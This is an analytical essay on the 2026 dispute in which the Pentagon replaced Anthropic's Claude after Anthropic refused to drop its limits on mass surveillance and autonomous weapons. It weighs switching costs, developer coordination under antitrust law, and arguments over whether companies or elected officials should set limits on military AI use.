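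The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the beginning of September. Michael said that month that about a tenth of the classified work had yet to move, so the Pentagon apparently missed the deadline, though not by much. It expected to finish by October but does not seem to have announced that it has.

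## Whether competition between suppliers defeats restraint

The day after Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work. Many people drew the conclusion that competition makes developer restraint pointless. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The military can find another model nearly as good as the restricted one.
2. At least one rival will accept the military's terms.
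3. The military can afford to switch.
4. A restriction by one developer therefore costs that developer business and prevents nothing.

The premises are matters of degree. A rival supplier's system may be slightly worse and expensive to install, so a military may accept a small restriction rather than switch.

### When a buyer switches

Switching cost is what a customer must spend in money, time and lost performance to replace one supplier with another. A supplier's quality lead is how much more its model is worth to the buyer than the best unrestricted alternative, after allowing for price. A buyer that cares only about the value it gets will keep a restricted supplier as long as:

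*value lost to the restriction ≤ quality lead + switching cost*

Suppose model A without restrictions would be worth 100 to a military, and its maker's restriction reduces that value by 5. Unrestricted model B is worth 90, but switching to it subtracts 15. Staying with A yields 95 and switching to B yields 75, so the military stays. A's maker could impose restrictions that reduced A's value by up to 25 before it lost the customer. The table varies these numbers.

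| Change from the example | Keep A | Move to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 75 | Keeps A |
| The restriction costs 30 | 70 | 75 | Switches |
| B improves to 98 | 95 | 83 | Keeps A |
| Switching is free | 95 | 90 | Keeps A |
| B improves to 98 and switching is free | 95 | 98 | Switches |
| A falls behind, to 75 | 70 | 75 | Switches |

A developer can restrict how a military uses its model and still keep the customer if the model is better than its competitors' or if switching suppliers is hard or expensive. When the model is barely better and switching is easy and cheap, the developer will lose the customer over almost any restriction.

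A military is more likely to switch suppliers if it plans further ahead, because it pays the switching cost once but loses value to the restriction every year. If the restriction reduces A's value by 15 a year, a military looking one year ahead keeps A, which is worth 85 against 75 for B after the switching cost. Over five years A is worth 425 and B is worth 435, after subtracting the one-time switching cost of 15 from 450, so the military switches. A military that has not yet installed either model must pay to install whichever it picks, so only A's higher quality gives it a reason to accept the restriction. Absorption therefore strengthens a developer's position for a while, but also gives the buyer a reason to prepare alternatives.

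A buyer can also split its purchases, using A for most work and B only for what A's maker forbids. If B does that work almost as well and the military has already approved B, the restriction barely limits what the military can do. A's maker keeps nearly all its business, but the forbidden use still goes ahead.

### Limits on uses the Pentagon said it did not plan

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, Anthropic's limits on those two uses ruled out nothing the military planned to do, and the formula predicts that it would keep Claude. It could also have kept Claude for intelligence analysis and bought another model for anything Anthropic ruled out. It did neither, so the restriction must have had some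 drawback for the military other than ruling out planned uses.

Part of that cost may come from losing insurance against a change of plans in a war. A 5 percent chance of badly needing a forbidden use worth 600 has an expected cost of 30, which exceeds the limit of 25 in the example. Unclear wording adds to the cost, because the Pentagon might plan searches that Anthropic would call mass surveillance but the Pentagon would not. Lawyers would then have to check lawful work that resembled a forbidden use.

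Precedent could be a greater burden than either. If the Pentagon accepted one company's limits, others could ask for their own, and Anthropic could ask for more in the next contract. If seven more suppliers each set a limit with a burden of 5, the total would rise from 5 to 40, or somewhat less if the limits overlapped. The record supports this explanation. Secretary Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo applied to every supplier and came out weeks before the ultimatum to Anthropic, and his complaint of a "veto" was an objection to who decides. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche likewise said the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems.

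OpenAI's agreement fits this explanation only in part. Its limits on the same two subjects largely follow existing law and policy, so the Pentagon conceded little about who decides. But the technical control OpenAI says it kept would let it interrupt military work more easily than Anthropic could. A department worried mainly about interruptions should have found that harder to accept.

Fear of precedent explains why the Pentagon refused the clause better than it explains the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon could have avoided setting a precedent by walking away. Punishing Anthropic makes sense as strategy if the Pentagon wanted to discourage the next supplier from asking for a similar clause. A buyer that negotiates with many companies can gain from a reputation for harshness, even if it loses more by punishing one supplier than was at stake in the dispute. The punishment also makes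 sense if officials were angry at public criticism, as Judge Lin found but the appeals court did not.

### How quickly replacements arrived

The Pentagon easily found companies that would accept its terms, and had announced agreements with eight by May. Smaller firms benefited too. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that defense AI startups were suddenly getting calls from generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors.

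Getting the replacements into service took longer. In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By late August it had removed 90 percent of Anthropic's products, according to BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026). Two weeks later, Under Secretary Michael gave the same figure for classified work. The last tenth was therefore apparently the hardest to remove, though the two figures may not count the same things.

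*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon missed its own deadline because Claude was in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story.

Accounts differ on how smoothly the transition went. Michael called it "great" and said that Maven had moved to other models months before September. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026). Both men had reason to play down the difficulty. The BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said that the military was still actively using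 Claude to analyze data in the last days of September (Hronika.info, *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту*, 2026). Michael could still be right about Maven if that work was happening outside it.

Replacing Claude was much harder for contractors, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade associations filed with the appeals court in April. Companies could not simply uninstall Claude, because many had used it to write code throughout their products and often could not tell which lines it had written. Some had found no workable substitute for certain tasks, and others expected to need at least six months of development to match their existing security. The Pentagon's removal memo gave contractors 180 days to certify compliance, but TechNet wrote that contracting officers were demanding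 action within days or weeks. Only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption, which was temporary and required a plan showing that no alternative existed.

The associations supported Anthropic, so they had an interest in making the costs look large. Even so, the brief points to a gap in the simple formula, because a buyer compares the restriction with its own switching cost, and much of the cost of leaving Claude fell on contractors. They may later recover some of it through higher prices, but the Pentagon did not have to pay it when it made the decision.

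The next switch should be easier. Much of the delay in 2026 came from approving and testing models and connecting them to existing systems, work the Pentagon had done for Claude but not for its rivals. Vincent reported that even on the unclassified GenAI.mil, ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months after officials promised them in December 2025. The Pentagon has now done that work for several suppliers, and both Pentagon policy and NSPM-11 favor keeping more than one.

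Deeper use could make switching models harder again. Office staff can chat with one model about as easily as with another, but agents that carry out long tasks inside command systems would depend more on one model's particular behavior, and testers would have to repeat their work for each replacement. The Pentagon can limit this by paying to keep two models running in every important system.

### How close the rivals are

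The Pentagon has published no test results, so the only public evidence on how the replacements perform in classified work is Michael's report that Maven's users were happier with them. He was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude the military had, and Anthropic was unlikely to deliver a newer one.

He also told reporters that the leading company changes "every month", "maybe every week". A developer that leads in the spring may trail by the fall, so it can't count on a lead in quality to protect its restrictions over a contract of several years.

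Militaries do seem to tolerate a supplier's restrictions while it has a large lead. The National Security Agency reportedly adopted Mythos during the removal of Claude, which is what the formula predicts if nothing else came close to Mythos for finding software flaws. But the terms of that arrangement are not public, so Anthropic may have had to make concessions.

Open-weight models limit how much a military can lose when companies refuse to supply it, because a military that has installed one can fall back on it. If an open model is worth 70 in the example and costs 15 to adopt, a developer of A could make the military give up at most 45, even if every other company refused to sell. That maximum falls as open models improve.

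### What a lone restriction can still achieve

The evidence from 2026 supports the three premises fairly well, though switching suppliers took months and was costly for contractors. The conclusion needs more care because it makes separate claims about what a developer loses by imposing a restriction and what the restriction prevents.

Competition explains only a small part of what refusing cost Anthropic. Most of the money at risk was in its business with other agencies and contractors, which the government threatened by going well beyond a change of supplier. A developer that faced only competition could afford to refuse quite easily.

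Restrictions can also delay a use, which helps if the law or the technology changes in the meantime. Drug makers' restrictions delayed executions for years but did not stop them. Anthropic's refusal may have delayed little, since the Pentagon said it had no plans for the two forbidden uses and other suppliers' models were in service within months. Switching suppliers can also interrupt work that nobody objected to, such as translation or aircraft maintenance.

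A refusal can set a norm for companies that don't refuse. OpenAI published its red lines on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons two days after Anthropic's public refusal, and Google's reported terms mention the same subjects. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to raise them with a customer that wanted no limits. Their wording gives the Pentagon much more room than Anthropic's did, so the norm that spread was weak. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause only after complaints from staff and customers, who could compare the original clause with what Anthropic had turned down.

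Lawmakers may learn from a refusal too. Before 2026, few members of Congress had reason to ask what a contract for a language model allowed. Less than four months after the dispute became public, the Senate Armed Services Committee had drafted rules on autonomous weapons with support from both parties. Some of its members had worked on the subject for years, so the draft cannot be credited to the dispute alone, and it is not yet law.

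The effect on recruitment is plausible but hard to measure. Few people can train a leading model, and several left Google over its Pentagon agreement. A developer that refuses military terms might attract people like those who left but lose others who want to work on defense. No published figures show which group is larger.

### When several developers hold the same line

The substitution argument applies to a developer acting alone. If the makers of A and B both impose the same restriction, the military's best unrestricted alternative might be model C, worth only 60. With a switching cost of 15, the military would then accept restrictions that reduce A's value by up to 55, compared with 25 when B was available. Two companies can therefore maintain a restriction that neither could maintain alone, as long as neither drops it.

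In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain why companies may give in even when all of them would prefer the limit to hold. The paper is about investment in safety. A company that cuts its testing can release its product sooner, which pushes its rivals to cut theirs. The companies end up in roughly the same competitive position, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. In a 2026 statement, senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged the same "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

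The reasoning carries over to military terms. Suppose that two developers each decide whether to keep their limits, and that the payoffs to one of them, counting money, reputation and its own values, are these:

| This developer's choice | The other keeps its limits | The other accepts any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its limits | 10 | 0 |
| Accepts any lawful use | 8 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability this developer assigns to the other keeping its limits. Askell and colleagues assume that cooperating is rational when its expected payoff is higher than that of defecting. Here, 10*p* must exceed 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two thirds. The developer needs to be fairly confident that its rival will keep its limits too, because holding out alone is the worst result.

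Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other will probably cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses little.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by defecting while the other cooperates.
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot if both defect.

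The government worsened two of these conditions in early 2026. The designation made holding out alone much worse for a developer. If that payoff falls from 0 to minus 5, the developer needs to be about 82 percent sure that its rival will also hold out. The classified agreements that went to other companies raised the reward for accepting. If the payoff for accepting while the other holds out rises from 8 to 12, keeping the limits is irrational in a single round, even for a developer certain that its rival will keep them.

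Trust was also low, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI had each disparaged the other side's safeguards. Askell and colleagues think a one-round model is probably too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust by reciprocating and by punishing defection. But they add that companies must be able to tell whether a rival has kept its word. Developers can't read each other's Pentagon contracts, and secrecy hides how the military uses the models, so a company could abandon a shared limit without its partners finding out.

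The paper's examples of industry self-regulation point to another difficulty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar program for chemical makers, probably in part because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear program and impose real penalties. In military AI, the government would have to back up the companies' agreement, but it is also the customer that wants the limits removed.

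### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each developer may decide for itself not to sell AI for a particular purpose, and may copy a rival's policy. Rivals take a much greater legal risk if they promise each other to refuse the same customer on the same terms.

Two Supreme Court cases suggest how a court might view an agreement among AI developers to limit how their systems are used. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding and refused to consider its argument that price competition leads to unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The customer in that case was a government, and the lawyers lost despite claiming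 a public purpose. AI developers could answer that they want limits on use, not a higher price, and a court might then weigh the agreement's effects instead of condemning it outright. But the Justice Department, which enforces the antitrust laws, also defends the Pentagon in court, and the United States can seek triple damages when a violation injures it as a buyer.

Very little contact between companies can provoke a lawsuit, as a case filed on September 18, 2026 shows. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The suit does not concern military use. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its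 own and that the companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption.

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan 2026). On September 12 Amodei published an essay that called for cooperation on the pace of development and said the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. The heads of the other companies responded favorably. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the company did not think it had to wait for a waiver, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. The complaint cites no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns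 are fake.

The suit may well fail, since publicly agreeing that something is a good idea is different from promising to do it. But it seeks triple damages and an injunction, and the cost of defending such a case could discourage companies from discussing military limits at all. Anthropic's request for a waiver also became evidence against the company, so lawyers may now advise companies not to request one.

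The companies have little chance of getting an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Some critics outside government agree. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because industries have often used safety standards to limit competition.

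Antitrust specialists mostly favor guidance over an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts about slowing or coordinating releases, and nearly all of them opposed special legislation. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The two agencies are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

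The legal routes to cooperation between developers suit shared research on testing better than a shared refusal to serve the Pentagon. A business review letter would have to come from the Justice Department, which argued for Anthropic's exclusion. The Defense Production Act can protect agreements between competitors from antitrust claims, but only when the executive branch sponsors the agreements. Developers have more freedom to lobby together, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to Congress even when the companies would benefit from the result. A statute that bound every supplier would also remove the reward for accepting terms that a rival had refused.

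## Who should set the limits on military use

Whether a developer should set limits on military use is a separate question from whether those limits survive competition. Many of Anthropic's outside supporters in court did not address it and objected instead to the company's punishment. The docket of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic in April 2026 and one for the government. Nearly 150 former judges supporting the company wrote, as quoted by KVIA, "No one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic." The one brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who also accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

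Both sides therefore largely agree that a company may refuse to sell and that the government may buy elsewhere. Rozenshtein (2026) concludes in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that neither side "gets to conscript the other". The two sides disagree about whether a company may sell its product to the military and still restrict how it is used.

### Conditions and vetoes

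A condition is a rule covering a whole class of uses, which the maker states before the sale. The buyer can read it, refuse it or buy something else for the forbidden work. A veto is the power to block a particular use once the buyer has the product. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea was a veto. Anthropic's two bans were conditions, because they had always been in its terms and the company could not stop a copy of Claude on a military network.

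According to Scientific American, a senior official complained of a "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's restrictions and said negotiating individual uses with the company was unworkable. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, suggested that surveillance may be impossible to define now that AI can analyze any large collection of data, or that officials may want the forbidden uses and prefer not to admit it. Either way, someone has to decide the borderline cases, and a vaguely worded condition gives the company a veto over them if it decides them during an operation.

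Offering exceptions to a ban on a military use, as Anthropic reportedly did, can leave the company with decisions to make after both sides have signed the contract, whereas a flat ban does not.

Limits are also hard to enforce. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary describes OpenAI's right to end its Pentagon contract as an "enforcement paradox". A condition that a company can't enforce is little more than a request, but enforcing it by cutting off service can interrupt a war. The buyer's dependence makes this worse. The Pentagon could easily have rejected a ban in 2024, but walking away from one was much harder once Maven relied on Claude.

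A contract can reduce these problems with narrow wording, an arbitrator with a security clearance, and a remedy that takes effect when the contract comes up for renewal.

### The accountability argument

The case against developers' limits starts from democratic control of the armed forces:

1. Officials who answer to voters should make decisions about the use of force.
2. A vendor's limits make some of those decisions.
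3. Voters cannot remove the vendor's executives.
4. The vendor has therefore taken a decision that belongs to the public.

*AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) bases the institute's position on the argument that decisions about fighting wars must stay with "constitutionally accountable officials". Deseret News (2026) reported that President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". According to Lawfare, Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company's position "undemocratic" because Congress writes the laws and no company should dictate policies beyond them.

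In a 2026 opinion article for The Washington Times, Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, compared Anthropic with the Ford Motor Company. He wrote that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers during World War II without asking to review target lists, and that no one asks the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve its flight path.

Critics of the Pentagon also take the argument seriously. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible" and warns that letting every contractor veto uses on moral grounds would create a patchwork of private restrictions. Rozenshtein would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then say which missions it could fly. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civil-military relations, argues that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". In his view, generals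 should advise against a decision they think is bad, but carry it out if it is lawful.

The second premise is the weakest. A company that refuses to support a use doesn't forbid the government from pursuing it, because officials can buy another model, pay for their own or ask Congress for a law. Feaver's rule applies to officers, who swear an oath and command the state's weapons, while suppliers do neither. The Ford example is also weaker than it looks. Ford's choice was not entirely free, because the government ordered an end to civilian car production in 1942, but officials used public legal powers to do so and had to answer for them.

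Defenders of the argument can reply that these alternatives may not be available in practice. Few companies make leading models, and replacing Claude took months. Thayer says a company cannot expect "the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems" while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. That argument is a good reason for the government to refuse vetoes and insist on an orderly exit. It is less persuasive against Anthropic's two conditions, because the Pentagon's contractor accepted them before the military came to depend on Claude, and the Pentagon later asked to change them.

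Accountability also requires officials to obey the law themselves. Newsday reports that 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former service secretaries, supported Anthropic in court. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), they argued in their brief that government actions without a legal foundation weaken the military. They objected to civilian leaders using national security powers as "retribution", a much narrower claim than saying companies should decide how the military fights.

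Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports making commanders responsible for how they use AI. He warns in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations that this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. Voters also can't hold officials to account for secret uses of AI.

### The reliability argument

Anthropic's reliability objection to autonomous weapons runs as follows:

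1. A model's maker knows more than the buyer about where the model fails.
2. In some uses, a failure would kill people or falsely incriminate them.
3. A maker may refuse to supply a product for a use that it knows to be unsafe.
4. An AI developer may therefore forbid such uses until its model is reliable enough.

Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI wrote in a brief supporting Anthropic that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". They worked for Anthropic's competitors, so they had no obvious commercial reason to help it. Their expertise in AI models lends less weight to the brief's case for banning domestic surveillance, which depends much less on technical knowledge.

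Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars, suggested a comparison with self-driving cars. Waymo, which operates them, expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Outsiders can check a standard like that. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable figure for autonomous weapons.

The main objection to letting developers set the limits is that, although they know the model, the military has a better understanding of the mission. On this view, developers should warn the military and let it decide. An error rate of one in twenty, for example, might be intolerable in peacetime but better than the alternative for soldiers under attack at night. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could sometimes reduce both military and civilian casualties.

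US law on defective military equipment divides the work in a similar way. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a contractor is generally not liable for a dangerous design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that officials did not. This gives the contractor good reason to disclose dangers while leaving the final decision about the design to the government.

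A developer can reply that a warning is not enough when other people bear the risk. A pilot who ignores an aircraft's limits endangers mainly the crew, but an officer who trusts a targeting model too much endangers mainly people on the ground, who had no part in the purchase and can't vote the officer's superiors out. The developer also can't sum up a language model's failures in a single number, the way a crane's maker can state a maximum load.

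This reply justifies a condition, provided that the developer will reconsider it as the model improves, but it gives almost no support for a veto. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw during an operation should tell the military at once, but it doesn't need the power to switch the model off. The reply is also a weak argument for limiting surveillance. An unreliable model might collect information about the wrong Americans, but making it perfectly reliable would make mass surveillance more effective.

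### The complicity argument

The complicity argument is that people should not knowingly help with a serious wrong, and that supplying a tool for a known purpose is a form of help. A company that believes a use is wrong may therefore decline to supply its product for it, even if the use is legal and the model would perform well.

The Catholic scholars would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons were perfectly reliable. In their tradition, a just use of force requires a human being to judge whether the harm is proportionate and whether the people under attack are legitimate targets. They regard these as moral judgments that a machine's pattern matching cannot replace. They acknowledge that Anthropic's objection to such weapons is weaker than theirs.

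The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute made a related legal argument, telling the court that making Anthropic change what Claude says would be compelled speech. In the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026), a group of former national security officials wrote that the government may not punish a company for its conscientious beliefs about dangerous uses.

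Whether a company can have a conscience is debatable, since its investors and staff may disagree with one another. Darden School of Business' *AI, Ethics and Business Collide in Anthropic’s Standoff with the Pentagon* (2026) advises leaders to consider employees, communities and society as well as investors. Anthropic has a better claim to a conscience than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to a public purpose alongside profit.

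Arnet (2026), in *Claude vs. The Pentagon*, asks readers how much a company should give up for its beliefs, and the answer isn't obvious. Willingness to lose money is good evidence that a company is sincere, though it doesn't show that its belief is correct. Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at the Hoover Institution, criticized Anthropic's ethics and pointed out that the Pentagon had said it did not contemplate either use. Henderson (2026), in *Should People Be Free To Deal With the Department of War?*, replied that he found it refreshing for a defense contractor's chief executive to give up a lucrative contract on principle.

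A more damaging objection is that Anthropic set its limits where it was convenient. Small Wars Journal points out that in December 2025 the company agreed to let the military use its models for missile and cyber defense. On this account, Anthropic objects only to military uses outside the guardrails it wrote itself.

Human rights groups make the same criticism from the opposite side. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that a system that ranks targets or interprets surveillance data becomes part of the chain leading to an attack. In a brief supporting neither party, four other groups argued that the Pentagon's existing use of Claude was illegal because it gave people too little time to judge whether targets were lawful. They also accused both parties of war crimes in Iran. The evidence for that accusation is thin, since no public record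 shows what Claude did in the war, but the criticism of Anthropic's line does not depend on it.

Anthropic's supporters can answer that people often accept one role in a war and refuse another without being hypocrites, as when a medic won't carry a rifle. But this defense works only if Anthropic's line follows a real moral difference. The difference between a weapon that needs no human approval and a system in which an officer approves hundreds of targets a day may be smaller than Anthropic's two categories suggest.

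The complicity argument supports refusing to sell and, somewhat less clearly, selling with conditions. It supports cutting off service during an operation only in extreme cases, for example if a company learned that soldiers were using its model to carry out a massacre. Terms allowing "any lawful use" would not cover such a crime, and no mandate from voters would excuse it. In an ordinary dispute, suddenly withdrawing service could endanger soldiers and civilians who had nothing to do with the disputed use.

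### The gap argument

The last argument treats developers as temporary substitutes for legislators:

1. Much of the law on surveillance assumes that people do the searching and analysis, which makes watching everyone too slow and expensive.
2. AI removes that practical limit, and the law has not yet replaced it.
3. Some harm done in the meantime will be difficult to undo.
4. Developers can refuse to take part now, so they should hold the line until the law catches up.

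The fullest version concerns surveillance and appears in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT. According to the filing, a panel advising the director of national intelligence observed in 2022 that no one would have let the government make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had much the same effect. US Special Operations Command, for instance, bought access to a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.

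The two groups also argue that "lawful" is a weak safeguard when the executive branch defines it in secret. After September 11, 2001, Justice Department lawyers approved the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's torture program in opinions that the public saw only years later. Independent lawyers then widely rejected the reasoning. A developer that had promised to support every lawful use would have had to rely on those opinions without being able to read them.

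Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that contract negotiations are settling the most important questions about military AI, whereas nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research are subject to binding international agreements. A second Lawfare article calls the American version of this "regulation by contract".

Opponents can object that legislators sometimes leave a gap in the law on purpose. Congress had a chance to limit the government's purchases of personal data in 2024, for example, but did not pass a law. A company that disagrees with the result can always claim that the law hasn't caught up, but nobody has appointed it to make that judgment. Companies also can't be relied on to maintain limits, as OpenAI and Google showed when they abandoned their pledges. Anthropic's own limits may not cover the whole gap. The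 ACLU and CDT cite reports that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages.

A developer can reply that its terms, unlike laws, bind only customers who accept them, and that Congress can replace them whenever it likes. This reply is convincing if the developer promises in advance to accept what Congress decides, even if Congress allows the use. Without that promise, the developer is defending its own view of what the law should be, and the complicity argument would be a more honest basis for the refusal.

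The gap argument supports conditions that the developer publishes and applies to every customer. It counts against letting an executive veto uses privately, case by case, because those decisions are as hidden from the public as a secret legal opinion.

It also makes legislation urgent, and the two sides are close on this point. Leamer, who wants the Pentagon to replace Anthropic, says the debate about AI in war belongs in Congress, the executive branch and the public square. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules because only a statute would survive a change of supplier or president. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive branch obtain congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This would give elected officials, but not companies, a veto.

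### Two invented cases

An argument that sounds right when applied to Anthropic should also give sensible answers about companies with less sympathetic motives.

In the first case, a company offers its country's air force a long-range missile on the condition that the air force never fires it at one named country, although the missile works equally well everywhere. In the second, a developer bans the use of its model for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, then lifts both bans when a president it favors takes office, even though neither the model nor the law has changed.

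| Argument | The missile maker's ban | The developer's change of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Opposes it, because choosing enemies is a central political decision | Opposes the original bans but not their removal |
| Reliability | Gives no support | Gives no support, because the model is no safer |
| Complicity | Supports it if the belief behind it is sincere | Can support it if the company expects the new government to behave better |
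| Gap in the law | Gives no support, because existing law already covers decisions to go to war | Gives no support, because the gap is the same size |

The missile maker's ban could do harm even in peacetime, because the named country would have less to fear from an attack. Governments do set such limits for each other. The United States, for example, did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia until November 2024, but elected officials made that decision and had to defend it to voters. A government should turn down the missile maker's offer, and if nobody else makes a suitable missile, it has a good case for using its legal powers to compel production.

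Anthropic's bans, unlike the missile maker's, restrict methods regardless of the enemy. The reliability and gap arguments can explain why that difference matters, but the complicity argument can't, because it applies equally to any sincere belief, wise or foolish. Complicity alone is therefore a better reason to stay out of the arms business than to sell weapons with political conditions.

The second case concerns whether a developer's stated reasons are its real ones. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, apparently referring to Anthropic. The criticism seems unfair, because Anthropic had the same two bans under President Biden, when Claude first reached classified networks in November 2024.

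Rozenshtein imagines the reverse case, in which a new administration takes office in 2029 and one of its suppliers, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the president should be free to drop xAI. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to set conditions has to accept that other companies will set conditions they dislike, while those who want the government to punish Anthropic must accept that a president they distrust could use the same power.

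Anthropic's and Meta's policies leave some room for the favoritism in the second case, since both can give some governments wider permission than others. A developer could reduce the suspicion by publishing in advance its conditions for lifting a ban, such as a low enough error rate in independent tests.
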